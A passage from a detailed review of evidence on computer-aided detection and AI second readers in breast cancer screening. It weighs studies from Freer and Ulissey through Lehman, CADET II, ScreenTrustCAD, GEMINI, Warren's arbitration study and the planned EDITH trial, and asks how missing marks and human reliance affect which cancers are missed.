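The 2008 study offers some support for the later finding about ability. It scored readers and features using results from both sessions, with and without CAD, which avoids selecting people for a lucky unaided session. Correct prompts helped the less effective readers most, chiefly on features of moderate difficulty. The most effective 10–20% of readers seemed to do worse on some moderately difficult features when CAD had correctly marked them, which missing marks cannot explain. Alberdi and colleagues suggested that prompts distract these readers,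 or that they learn from so many false prompts to treat a mark on a doubtful feature as a reason to be less suspicious. The gain on marked cancers might be negative for these readers, although this too is an exploratory result from the same trial.

### What a study has to record

The total number of cancers detected is a poor measure of whether readers miss more of the cancers the aid fails to mark. Suppose a service screens 100,000 women, of whom 900 have a visible cancer, and the aid fails to mark 14% of those cancers. If readers' sensitivity falls by 7 percentage points on these 126 cancers, they miss about nine more. Chance alone could easily change the number of cancers in such a group by 30 from one year to the next, and extra detections among the marked cancers could offset the nine.

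To detect the loss, a study needs to record whether the aid marked the right place, only other places or nothing for each cancer. It should also record where the reader thought the cancer was, so that a recall for the wrong location isn't counted as a detection. And it needs an unaided read of the same case.

Recording readers' decisions before and after they switch on the prompts could miss part of the harm, as Alberdi and colleagues explain in a handbook chapter on the risks of CAD. A reader who is unsure about a case, and knows that prompts are coming, may provisionally choose "no recall" where a reader without CAD would have recalled the woman. If no prompt then appears on the cancer, the decision stays the same. The record shows "no recall" both times, so CAD appears to have had no influence. The unaided decision therefore has to come from a session in which the reader expects no prompts,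 with the order of the sessions randomised.

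## What large evaluations of older computer-aided detection found

Most American clinics were using CAD before researchers had studied it on a large scale in everyday practice. Those studies covered hundreds of thousands of women, so they avoided the unusual mix of cases in the reading experiments. But the largest ones compared only overall results with and without CAD, and did not record whether the software had marked the cancers that readers missed.

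### How CAD spread in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved CAD for mammography in 1998. The early evidence came mostly from tests on selected mammograms. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites, for example, a 2000 study in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have prevented 77% of those misses. This estimate assumes that readers act on every correct mark, but readers in the UK trial of ImageChecker failed to recall about 12% of the women whose cancers it had marked.

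The FDA anticipated that the absence of a mark could mislead people. It required radiologists to interpret the mammogram before looking at the marks, and told them not to disregard a finding just because CAD had not marked it.

In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). In 2002, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

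*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* attributes the higher payment to a shortage of radiologists caused by low fees for reading mammograms. In AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, who led several of the evaluations, also pointed to radiologists' legitimate fear of missing cancers. By 2015, Medicare was paying roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers over $20, and CAD was costing the country more than $400 million a year.

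CAD's rapid adoption made it harder to evaluate, because clinics that bought it tended to use it on every mammogram. This left few unaided readings from the same place and period for comparison.

### Decisions recorded before and after the marks

One way to test CAD in a clinic is to follow the FDA's prescribed routine and record the radiologist's decision before and after the marks appear. Any cancer the radiologist recalls only after seeing the marks counts as a gain from CAD.

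In 2001, Freer and Ulissey published a study of 12,860 women at a community breast centre. Radiologists found 41 cancers before they saw the CAD marks and 8 more afterwards, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, or about 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer. The share of cancers at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%, and Freer and Ulissey concluded that CAD could increase the detection of early cancers without an undue effect on recalls. But eight cancers is a small number, and allowing for chance, the true gain could have been from about 3 to 16.

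CAD marked 40 of the 49 cancers, and the figures imply that radiologists had found the other nine on their own. But the 49 included only cancers that radiologists found, either before or after seeing the marks. Cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed were not counted, so the result does not show that radiologists were good at finding unmarked cancers.

The design also cannot show whether computer-aided detection caused radiologists to miss cancers. Under the FDA's rule, radiologists could add recalls after seeing the marks but were not supposed to withdraw any because a mark was missing. If expecting the marks made their first reading worse, the study would have attributed any resulting misses to unaided reading.

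Suppose there are 50 cancers, and a reader in a clinic without CAD would find 42 of them. In a clinic with CAD, she looks less carefully because she expects marks to follow, and finds 38. The marks then lead her to three of the four she would have found without CAD, but the fourth has no mark. In the study, CAD would appear to have helped her find three more cancers, but her total of 41 is one fewer than she would have found without it.

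*Screening mammograms*, by Morton, Whaley and colleagues, used the same design for 21,349 mammograms. The larger sample reduces the role of chance, but the study had no readings by anyone who expected no help from CAD.

Lehman and colleagues write that, in the most optimistic view, CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. Even if that were right, CAD would find only about one extra cancer per thousand women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

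### Clinics before and after they introduced CAD

Comparing a clinic's results before and after it introduces CAD can show losses as well as gains, because the comparison is based on the cancers that radiologists find. But the women screened, the staff and the equipment may also change over the same period.

In 2004, Gur and colleagues published a comparison of this kind from an academic practice with 24 radiologists. The practice found 3.49 cancers per thousand mammograms without CAD and 3.55 with it, an increase of 1.7%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 11% to a rise of 19%, so CAD could have raised detection almost as much as Freer and Ulissey reported or lowered it by about a ninth. Among the seven radiologists who read the most mammograms, detection fell by 3.2%, a change that chance could also easily explain.

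Fenton's first large study, in 2007, used records on 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. After seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker during the study, their recall rate rose by about three percentage points and their biopsy rate rose by a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% (95% confidence interval 76.3 to 84.0) to 84.0% (77.3 to 89.4), but the increase could have been due to chance because only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led clinics to recall about 157 women for each extra cancer detected, compared with about 19 in Freer and Ulissey's study.

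Sensitivity may have risen because radiologists became more willing to recall women in general, rather than because the marks pointed them to cancers. The share of cancer-free women they recalled rose from 9.8% to 12.8%, which multiplied the odds of recall by about 1.35. If the odds had risen by the same factor for women with cancer, sensitivity would have reached about 84.7%, slightly above what radiologists achieved. A greater willingness to recall could also have hidden some drop in detection of cancers that CAD did not mark.

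Fenton and colleagues followed this with a larger study in 2011, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*, which covered 684,956 women and more than 1.6 million film mammograms. According to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011), 25 of the study's 90 facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months.

The table compares results without and with CAD and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available. The figures for Fenton's studies cover only the facilities that adopted CAD. The 2011 detection rates come from *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (Yee, 2011), and the recall rates come from NEJM Clinician.

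| Study | Setting | Cancers found per 1,000, without CAD | With CAD | Recall rate, without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gur, 2004 | One practice, 115,571 mammograms | 3.49 | 3.55 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Fenton, 2007 | 7 facilities, 116,086 mammograms | 4.15 (3.72–4.60) | 4.20 (3.51–4.98) | 10.1% (9.9–10.3) | 13.2% (12.8–13.6) |
| Fenton, 2011 | 25 facilities | 3.6 | 3.2 | 8.4% | 8.9% |
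| Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | 66 facilities, 625,625 mammograms | 4.10 (3.6–4.6) | 4.06 (3.8–4.4) | 9.1% (8.4–9.8) | 8.7% (8.1–9.4) |

The fall from 3.6 to 3.2 with CAD in the 2011 study disappeared when Fenton's team adjusted for differences in the women, the registry and the year. The adjusted odds of finding a cancer were almost the same with and without CAD (odds ratio 1.01, where 1 means no difference). Sensitivity did not differ significantly (odds ratio 1.06), but specificity was significantly lower with CAD (odds ratio 0.87).

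### Lehman's comparison within radiologists

Lehman and colleagues analysed digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when CAD had become more familiar. Their data came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of registries that links mammograms to cancer records. Of the 625,625 examinations, 271 radiologists read 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without. The researchers followed each woman for a year, or until her next screen if that came sooner, and identified 3,159 cancers.

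Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD (95% confidence interval 83.6 to 86.9) and 87.3% without it (84.5 to 89.7). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.81 (0.60 to 1.10), so there might have been no difference in sensitivity. Specificity was almost identical, at 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. There were 0.76 interval cancers per thousand examinations with CAD and 0.62 without, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

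Differences between the two groups of women may have biased the comparison. Lehman and colleagues describe the groups as similar in time since their last mammogram, but 73% of examinations with CAD came about a year after the previous one, compared with 57.5% of those without CAD. Yearly screening leaves less time for a cancer to grow large enough to see easily. In Fenton's 2007 data, sensitivity was 77.3% for women last screened 9 to 15 months earlier and 88.2% for those last screened 21 to 27 months earlier. If the same sensitivities applied to Lehman's groups, the difference in screening intervals alone would lower sensitivity in the CAD group by about 1.7 points, which is most of the 2-point gap between the groups.

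The researchers adjusted for time since the last mammogram, along with age, race or ethnicity, year and registry. The adjusted result still leaned towards lower sensitivity with CAD, so the screening interval probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the two groups may have differed in ways the registries did not record. Information on breast density, for example, was missing for 40% of the examinations without CAD and only 14% of those with it.

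Radiologists who use CAD may also differ in skill from those who do not. To deal with this, Lehman's team looked separately at the 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without:

| Same 107 radiologists | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 337,572 | 45,990 |
| Sensitivity | 83.3% (81.0–85.6) | 89.6% (86.0–93.1) |
| Specificity | 90.7% (89.8–91.7) | 89.6% (88.6–91.1) |

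Sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). From a starting sensitivity of 89.6%, that interval corresponds to a fall of between less than half a point and 18 points.

The result is imprecise because these radiologists seldom worked without CAD, with the median radiologist using it for 93% of examinations. At the study's overall rate of about five cancers per thousand, the 45,990 unaided examinations would have included about 230 cancers, or roughly two per radiologist. The radiologists would have missed about 24 of these. If they had missed 15 more, the difference would have disappeared.

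Lehman and colleagues were concerned by the lower sensitivity but advised caution because the finding came from a subgroup analysis. They were more confident that CAD had no established benefit, and questioned why insurers should keep paying extra for it. In an accompanying commentary, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare coverage. He argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies have shown that they work in practice.

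### Whether missing marks caused the fall

Lehman's team suggested that missing marks might have contributed. They cited the Seattle experiment, in which radiologists were less likely to report visible lesions without calcifications if CAD had not marked them. But the registries did not record where the software had placed its marks, so a cancer missed with CAD could have been unmarked, wrongly marked or correctly marked. Missed cancers that were correctly marked would count against the explanation.

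The fall is also probably too large for missing marks alone to explain. Suppose CAD failed to mark the right place on 20% of the cancers and made no difference to the other 80%. For overall sensitivity to fall by 6.3 points, radiologists' detection of the cancers without a correct mark would have to fall by about 32 percentage points. Readers in the UK trial found only 43% of such cancers unaided, so a drop that large would mean missing about three-quarters of the ones they could find. If detection of these cancers fell by 7 points, as in Seattle, overall sensitivity would fall by only 1.4 points. Missing marks could therefore account for much of the 2-point gap in the main comparison, but probably not for the whole gap among the 107 radiologists.

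A general reluctance to recall women doesn't explain much of the drop in sensitivity either. When using CAD, the radiologists recalled slightly fewer cancer-free women, but the same proportional decrease among women with cancer would have lowered sensitivity by only about one percentage point.

Differences between workplaces are a stronger rival explanation. According to Lehman and colleagues, the radiologists worked at some sites with CAD and others without it. Comparing each radiologist's results with and without CAD removes differences in skill between radiologists, but not differences between sites in patients, equipment or access to earlier mammograms. The analysis adjusted for age, race or ethnicity, and time since the last mammogram. It did not adjust for calendar year, even though digital mammography with CAD rose from 5% of screening mammograms in the wider network in 2003 to 83%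 in 2012.

Radiologists may also have used CAD on the harder mammograms, as Lehman's team acknowledged. The fee for using CAD makes this less likely, since it gave clinics a reason to run the software on every mammogram. But a clinic could collect the fee however closely the radiologist looked at the marks, so we might learn little about how the radiologist used CAD from the label "with CAD". The 2011 study by Fenton's team had a similar weakness, because it assumed that facilities used CAD for every mammogram once they had adopted it.

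Inexperience with the software is a less convincing explanation. When Lehman and colleagues excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD, the main comparison's results did not change. Fenton's team found much the same in 2007 after excluding the first three months. These checks mainly rule out early difficulties. Radiologists could still have come to rely more on the marks as they gained experience, and a comparison that starts after the first year would include any resulting harm.

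False prompts could also cause radiologists to miss cancers, even ones that CAD had correctly prompted. Alberdi and colleagues listed the mental effort of processing prompts among the possible reasons why CAD made some readers less sensitive. A radiologist who dismisses thousands of false prompts might also start to dismiss correct ones. Researchers could not use the registry data to distinguish either effect from the effect of missing prompts.

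The types of cancer detected offer some indirect evidence. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is an early form of breast cancer in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. It often shows up as microcalcifications, which CAD marks especially well. In Fenton's 2007 study, detection of DCIS rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per thousand after facilities adopted CAD, while detection of invasive cancer fell from 2.98 to 2.63. In Lehman's study, the DCIS rate was 1.19 with CAD and 0.95 without, and the invasive rate was 2.91 with and 3.05 without.

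We would expect this pattern of more DCIS and fewer invasive cancers if readers using CAD found more of the cancers it marks well and fewer of those it marks less reliably. But only the difference in DCIS in Lehman's study was statistically significant. The lower detection rates for invasive cancer could be due to chance, and CAD marks most invasive cancers anyway. If the pattern is real, finding more DCIS does not make up for missing invasive cancers, because DCIS usually grows more slowly and does not always become dangerous.

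Lehman and colleagues also cited a large reader study of digital mammograms in which CAD had no effect on interpretation. Its researchers concluded that the marks had not influenced the radiologists overall. If so, the absence of a mark would do no harm. But the average effect would also be zero if gains and losses cancelled out, as they did for individual features in the UK trial.

### One reader with CAD instead of two readers

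British researchers tested whether CAD could replace one of the two people who read each mammogram. The Computer Aided Detection Evaluation Trial II (CADET II) compared a single reader using CAD with ordinary double reading at three English centres. The results appeared in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008).

The trial randomly assigned 31,057 women to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in a ratio of 1:1:28. Almost all the women therefore had their mammograms read both ways, which let the researchers compare the two methods on the same cancers. Among the 28,204 women in this group:

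| | Double reading | One reader with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 227 | 199 (87.7%) | 198 (87.2%) |
| Recall rate | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 21.1% | 18.0% |

The single reader with CAD found almost exactly as many cancers but recalled about 140 more women, a statistically significant increase. Across England's programme, a recall rate half a percentage point higher would mean about 11,000 more recalls a year.

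The two methods found nearly the same number of cancers, but many were found by only one of them. A follow-up analysis, *Mammographic features of breast cancers at single reading* (2010), reports that both methods found 170 of the cancers. Only double reading therefore found another 29, and only the single reader with CAD found another 28. A rough 95% confidence interval based on these counts runs from 7 percentage points fewer cancers with CAD to 6 points more, so the trial does not rule out a meaningful difference in either direction.

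The 170, 29 and 28 add up to all 227, so the trial counted only cancers that at least one of the two methods found. Including interval cancers that both methods missed would lower both sensitivities, and probably CAD's own sensitivity too.

The follow-up analysis also reports how often CAD marked each type of lesion correctly:

| Type of lesion | Share of the 227 cancers | Correctly marked by CAD |
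|---|---|---|
| Mass | 66% | 87% |
| Microcalcifications | 25% | 100% |
| Parenchymal deformity, a distortion of the breast tissue | 6% | 50% |
| Asymmetric density, an area denser than its counterpart in the other breast | 3% | 80% |

These percentages imply that CAD failed to mark the right place on about 28 of the cancers, or 12%. Double reading led to the recall of more of the deformities, the type that CAD marked least often. Missing marks may have discouraged the single reader from recalling them, but we would expect the same result even if the missing marks had no effect, because a second person can notice a deformity that both the first reader and the software miss. The single reader with CAD recalled more of the asymmetric densities, but this result is hard to interpret because there were only about seven of them.

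CADET II had no group in which one person read the mammograms without CAD, so it could not distinguish between these explanations, and its totals cannot show whether gains on some cancers offset losses on others.

The trial supports the conclusion that a programme at these three centres could have replaced one of its two readers with CAD and expected to find about as many cancers, but with more recalls. That matters to a service that is short of readers. But the trial doesn't show that CAD did the same job as a second reader. A second reader can recall a woman even if the first saw nothing suspicious, whereas CAD only marks areas for the first reader to accept or reject. If CAD leaves a cancer unmarked and the single reader misses it, nobody else looks at the mammogram.

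Systematic reviews from this period found little support for replacing a second reader with CAD. Lehman and colleagues cite a 2008 meta-analysis by Taylor and Potts, which pooled 10 studies and found that CAD significantly increased recalls without significantly improving cancer detection. In *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (2012), Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues looked for studies that directly compared one reader using CAD with two readers. They started with 1,049 abstracts, read 53 papers in full and kept four. They rated CADET II as moderate quality and warned that its results might not apply widely because the single readers were experienced radiologists.

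## AI as a separate second reader

In CADET II, the single reader could see what the software had marked. In a newer design, the AI replaces the second human reader and makes its own recall decision, which the first reader does not see. Replacing a reader appeals to services that are short of staff. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, cite a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the UK and a forecast that it will reach 40% by 2028.

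### What happens to a cancer the AI does not flag

Suppose a woman has a cancer that the AI scores below its threshold. If the human reader recalls her, the two decisions conflict and her case goes to arbitration. If the reader passes the mammogram, the decisions agree and she gets a normal result, without the check by a second person that ordinary double reading includes.

In this design, a missing flag cannot bias the first reader as long as the software withholds its result from them. Withholding is necessary because the result would usually be ready before the first read. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system silently at two London services, the AI typically finished 18 minutes after the X-ray, while the first human read came about two days later.

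The AI could still affect human decisions. Arbitrators usually see its output, so a missing flag could lead them to dismiss a cancer that the first reader had found. Readers might also look less carefully if they expect the AI to catch what they miss.

### How many cancers both miss

The cancers that nobody looks at again are those that both the AI and the reader miss:

P(both miss) = P(AI misses) × P(human misses given AI misses)

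In the Korean study of invasive cancers, the AI missed 14%, and radiologists had also missed about a third of those. At these rates, out of 1,000 cancers, the AI would miss 140, and the reader would also miss about 47 of them. The reader would flag the other 93 or so, which would go to arbitration.

The 14% is close to the British figure in *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence*, where an AI system missed 14.1% of 1,718 cancers that UK screening had found, and first readers missed 9.2%. Readers and AI find many of the same cancers difficult, so readers miss more than 9.2% of the cancers that AI misses. Multiplying the two rates gives 1.3%, or 13 cancers per 1,000 instead of 47, but this is too low because it treats the errors as independent.

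The figures of 13 and 47 differ partly because they come from different countries and different sets of cancers. Kelly and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring the AI and the first reader on the same women. Of 2,001 cancers diagnosed within 39 months, the AI missed 45.9% and the first reader missed 56.3%. If their errors were independent, they would have missed about 520 of the same cancers (26%). Together they flagged 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women before arbitration, so they missed roughly 820 of the same cancers (41%).

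Many of those 820 cancers were probably invisible at screening, which helps to explain the overlap. The 2,001 included some cancers that almost anyone would find and some that nobody could. Even if the misses were unrelated within each group, they would overlap heavily once the groups were combined.

Two human readers also miss many of the same cancers, so AI should be compared with the reader it replaces. In Kelly's data, before arbitration, replacing the second reader with AI lost 40 cancers that the human pair had flagged and gained 231 that the pair had not. Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023) attributes such gains to people and AI perceiving images slightly differently. The 40 losses are the cancers at issue here, because the first reader and the AI both passed them and only the second human reader flagged them. Thirty-five were invasive cancers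 or high-grade DCIS, so most were not trivial.

### ScreenTrustCAD

The first large test in live screening was ScreenTrustCAD, which ran at a Stockholm hospital from April 2021 to June 2022. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe how two radiologists and Lunit's AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's decisions. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case with the AI's score and markings in front of them. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found:

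| Who made the first reads | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. This was well within the trial's limit, which allowed up to 15% fewer.

The table also allows a rough check on the formula. The AI failed to flag 23 of the 269 cancers, and the first radiologist missed 8 of these, or 35%, which is close to the Korean figure of one third. Only the second radiologist found those 8, so a service that had replaced the second radiologist with AI would have missed them, but it would have found 19 others that neither radiologist flagged.

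Eight is a minimum, however, because the trial, like CADET II, could not count cancers that everyone missed. Two radiologists also read every mammogram in the trial, so neither of them read one knowing that only software would check it.

### The Scottish study of Mia

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report on GEMINI, which used a system called Mia in Aberdeen's screening service in 2023. Double reading and arbitration went on as usual, and none of the readers saw the AI's opinion. If Mia recommended recall and the routine process did not, two or three senior readers reviewed the case again with Mia's markings.

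Among 10,889 women, routine screening found 106 cancers. The AI system Mia flagged another 1,345 women. Senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 more cancers. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration without AI, so a reader had raised a concern and a colleague had overruled it.

That part of the study added AI to two human readers. De Vries and colleagues also used the recorded decisions to simulate several ways of replacing one reader with AI. In one, no second person read the mammogram if the first reader and Mia both recommended against recall. At one of Mia's more sensitive thresholds, this would still have found all 106 cancers and cut the human reading workload by 37%. Another used Mia's strictest threshold and also skipped the second person when the first reader and Mia both recommended recall. It would have cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer.

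The simulation lost none of 106 cancers, which is encouraging but not very precise, since the result is compatible with a true loss of up to about 3%. It also started from cancers that double reading had found, so cancers that both human readers missed will appear only in the interval-cancer results, which were not yet available. The simulation reused decisions from readers who were paired with a human colleague, so it could not show whether they would have read differently if paired with AI.

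### When arbitrators overrule a correct AI call

When the AI alone flags an examination, the patient is recalled only if the arbitrators agree. Warren and colleagues tested this with 45,602 past examinations from two London centres. They kept the first reader's original decision, used Google's AI as the second reader, and asked 22 NHS readers to arbitrate in pairs. The pairs looked at the current and earlier mammograms, then saw the AI's markings and the first reader's notes at the same time. For comparison, they also arbitrated the cases that arose when both readers were human.

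After arbitration, the AI pathway recalled 49.2% of all cancers diagnosed within 39 months, compared with 48.0% for the human pathway. Specificity was 96.8% for the AI pathway and 96.5% for the human pathway, so the two were about equally accurate. The AI pathway required far fewer first and second reads but 53% more arbitrations.

Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, about twice the 15.4% flagged by two human readers. Arbitration cut these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%, removing most of the AI pathway's advantage.

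The published percentages and counts imply the following results for the AI pathway:

| When the cancer was found | Cancers | Flagged before arbitration | Recalled after it | Dismissed though AI had flagged the woman | Dismissed when only the reader had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screen | 352 | 349 | 325 | 13 | 11 |
| Between screens | 136 | 44 | 12 | 28 | 4 |
| At the next screen | 235 | 80 | 19 | 52 | 9 |
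| All | 723 | 473 | 356 | 93 | 24 |

The arbitrators therefore overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer or later developed it. This is the opposite of an omission error, because the AI gave a warning and people rejected it. But the AI was correct only in that it had flagged the right women. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93. The AI had not marked the cancer in 36 of these, had marked the cancer and other places in 20, had marked only the cancer in 24, and had marked one of two or more cancers in 4.

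Arbitrators had good reason to reject marks in the wrong place. The 93 cases had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all the women with cancer. These false marks may have distracted readers or made the AI look unreliable.

Earlier mammograms also influenced the arbitrators' decisions. Three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women who went to arbitration in the AI pathway. A lesion that has not changed in three years looks less worrying, and the arbitrators knew that the AI had not compared the current mammogram with the earlier one. In Aberdeen, an unchanged appearance was also the most common reason for rejecting Mia's calls (54% of rejections).

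The AI displayed boxes without a score or an explanation, and only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve complained that it flagged too many calcifications.

The arbitrators' scepticism was mostly justified, because they also overruled the AI on 2,307 women who did not have cancer. If they had accepted every AI call, they would have recalled about 25 more healthy women for each extra woman with cancer. The clinic would still have missed some of those cancers, because it would have investigated the wrong place or found nothing yet to biopsy. The most troubling of the 93 cancers are the 13 that NHS readers had recognised at the original screen.

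### What a missing flag does at arbitration

The table's last column is more relevant to missed cancers that the AI does not flag. Panels dismissed 24 women with cancer whom only the first reader had recalled, including 11 whose cancers the original screen had found.

The AI marked nothing on about 20 (5.7%) of the cancers found at the original screen. The first reader had recalled about 17 of these women, and the panels dismissed 11 of them. The panels also dismissed about seven in ten of the healthy women whom only the first reader had recalled, by a rough calculation from the specificity figures. On these cases, the panels were barely better than chance at telling which women had cancer, although 17 cancers are too few to be sure.

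The missing flags may have contributed, because the panels saw images on which the AI had marked nothing. But these were probably subtle cancers, and panels vary even without AI. In the human pathway, the panels dismissed 26 of the same 352 cancers, all of which the original process had recalled. To isolate the effect of the missing flags, we would need to know what the panels decided about the same 17 women when they had a second human reader's opinion instead of the AI's.

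A missing flag can also lead to a missed cancer without biasing anyone. One of the London centres arbitrates only disagreements, so a woman whom both readers want to recall goes straight to the assessment clinic. If an AI replaces the second reader and doesn't flag a woman whom that reader would have recalled, her case goes to a panel that can overturn the first reader's decision to recall her.

Evidence from other studies is indirect. In the Milan experiment with deliberately wrong AI grades, radiologists abandoned a correct first impression in about a third of readings, and arbitrators could presumably be influenced in the same way. In the Swedish reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, however, there was little sign that discussing cases with AI did extra harm. The two radiologists initially flagged 318 cancers without AI and 295 with it. Discussion removed a net 11 cancers each time,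 leaving 307 and 284, so the whole difference of 23 arose during the initial reading, which is the stage that a separate second reader protects.

In both ScreenTrustCAD and the more recent *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, arbitrators saw the AI's output during the discussion. Neither study also had the same cases discussed without AI, a comparison needed to measure whether the output biased the arbitrators. Judging from how individual readers behave, it is plausible that arbitrators are swayed when the AI does not flag a case, but this has not been tested directly.

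Low trust in AI would not necessarily protect against this. A panel that sees the AI flag hundreds of healthy women may learn to ignore its flags but still be reassured when it marks nothing, because it flags so readily. The reassurance would usually be justified, since fewer than 1 in 50 of the women whom only the first reader recalled had cancer or developed it within 39 months.

### Whether readers relax when AI will check their work

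The idea that first readers will become less careful is still conjecture. Readers in double-reading programmes already know that someone else will read the same mammograms, so the question is whether they would rely more on an AI than on a colleague. They might if they heard that AI finds more cancers than people do. They might instead become more careful, because no other person would see a mammogram that they and the AI both passed.

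None of these studies could detect such a change. Warren's first reads date from 2011 to 2018, mostly from 2016, and the readers expected a human colleague to read after them. Kelly's main comparison also used old reads. The readers in Stockholm and Aberdeen knew that AI was running, but they still worked in human pairs.

Results from Aberdeen weakly suggest the opposite. Routine reading found 9.7 cancers per 1,000 women during the study, compared with 8.0 in earlier data from the same site, while the recall rate fell from 5.0% to 4.5%. De Vries and colleagues suggest that readers may have performed better because they knew they were in a study. They also mention natural variation and pandemic delays that gave cancers longer to grow. If being observed did improve performance, the improvement could fade once AI became routine.

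If readers did relax, the direct effect would be to miss more of the cancers the AI had not flagged. In the Korean example, suppose readers found 7 percentage points fewer of the 140 unflagged cancers, the same drop as among Seattle radiologists using CAD. They would miss about 10 more, and the number missed by both the readers and the AI would rise from 47 to 57 per 1,000 cancers. The 7-point figure is only illustrative, because the Seattle radiologists could see where CAD had placed its marks. The possible loss was smaller in Warren's AI pathway, because the AI had flagged all but about 12 of the 356 cancers that ended in recall.

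But a relaxed reader could also cause cancers to be missed even when the AI flags them. If the reader passes a woman they would normally have recalled, only the AI flags her, instead of both. Arbitrators reject most cases flagged only by the AI, and the senior readers in Aberdeen rejected 96% of them. Nearly all of those women were probably healthy, but Warren's results show that panels reject some real cancers too.

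### The EDITH trial

A British trial has begun to test AI as a replacement for the second reader. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) started in Cambridgeshire, according to a University of Cambridge announcement of 23 November 2026 reported in Zhang's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). The trial will cost £10 million and run for about three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

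The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centres. Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random, and will assign whole clinic days at random and in equal numbers to three arrangements:

- Two people read each mammogram, as they do now.
- One person reads first, and the AI then looks for cancers that the person may have missed.
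- The AI sorts the mammograms first. One person reads those with a low likelihood of cancer and two people read those with a high likelihood, all with the AI's decision available to them.

Arbitration settles disagreements in every group. According to the entry, at least one expert will look at every mammogram and at least two will make the final decisions about cancer. In the second group, the two-expert minimum can apply only to cases that the reader or the AI has flagged. If both pass a mammogram, only one person has seen it.

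Randomising clinic days lets the same readers work under all three arrangements, so differences in skill should not distort the comparison. But if readers became less careful on AI days and stayed that way on ordinary ones, the difference between the groups would understate the harm. Readers will also start with some experience of the AI. University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes a short set-up period at each centre in which two people read as usual but may also consider the AI's result.

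The main outcomes are cancer detection and recall. The trial is designed to detect a difference of at least 1 cancer per 1,000 women, a target based on the Swedish MASAI trial. An AI arrangement meets the recall criterion if it leads to no more than 2 extra recalls per 1,000. If the AI cannot read a woman's mammograms, for instance because she has breast implants, two people read them instead, and the analysis keeps her in her assigned group. The results will therefore reflect what a service would get in practice, but they will somewhat understate the AI's effect on the mammograms it can read.

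Neither main outcome would reveal a small loss among unflagged cancers, so the secondary outcomes are more informative. They include the arbitration rate and reader behaviour, which the researchers will study in relation to the AI product, its threshold, the reader's experience, the length of each batch and the time spent on the task. A planned comparison of AI products on mammograms from the trial could also help. If it covers the ordinary double-reading group, researchers could identify the cancers there that AI would not have flagged and check whether first readers found such cancers more often than first readers in the AI group did.

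The trial will also count interval cancers over three years and cancers found at the next screen. With 220,000 women in each group and about 3 interval cancers per 1,000, each group should have around 660. The two groups could differ by about 70 by chance. The trial should therefore detect a relative change of more than about 10% in the interval-cancer rate, but not 10 or 20 additional missed cancers.

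The main analysis will come at the end of the four-year trial, before the interval cancers are known. According to the registry entry, the last women are due to enrol in November 2028, so their three years of follow-up would end in November 2031. Complete interval-cancer results could therefore arrive in late 2031 at the earliest, or about a year later if recruitment takes the full three years from its start in November 2026.

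## AI that sorts and marks mammograms before they are read

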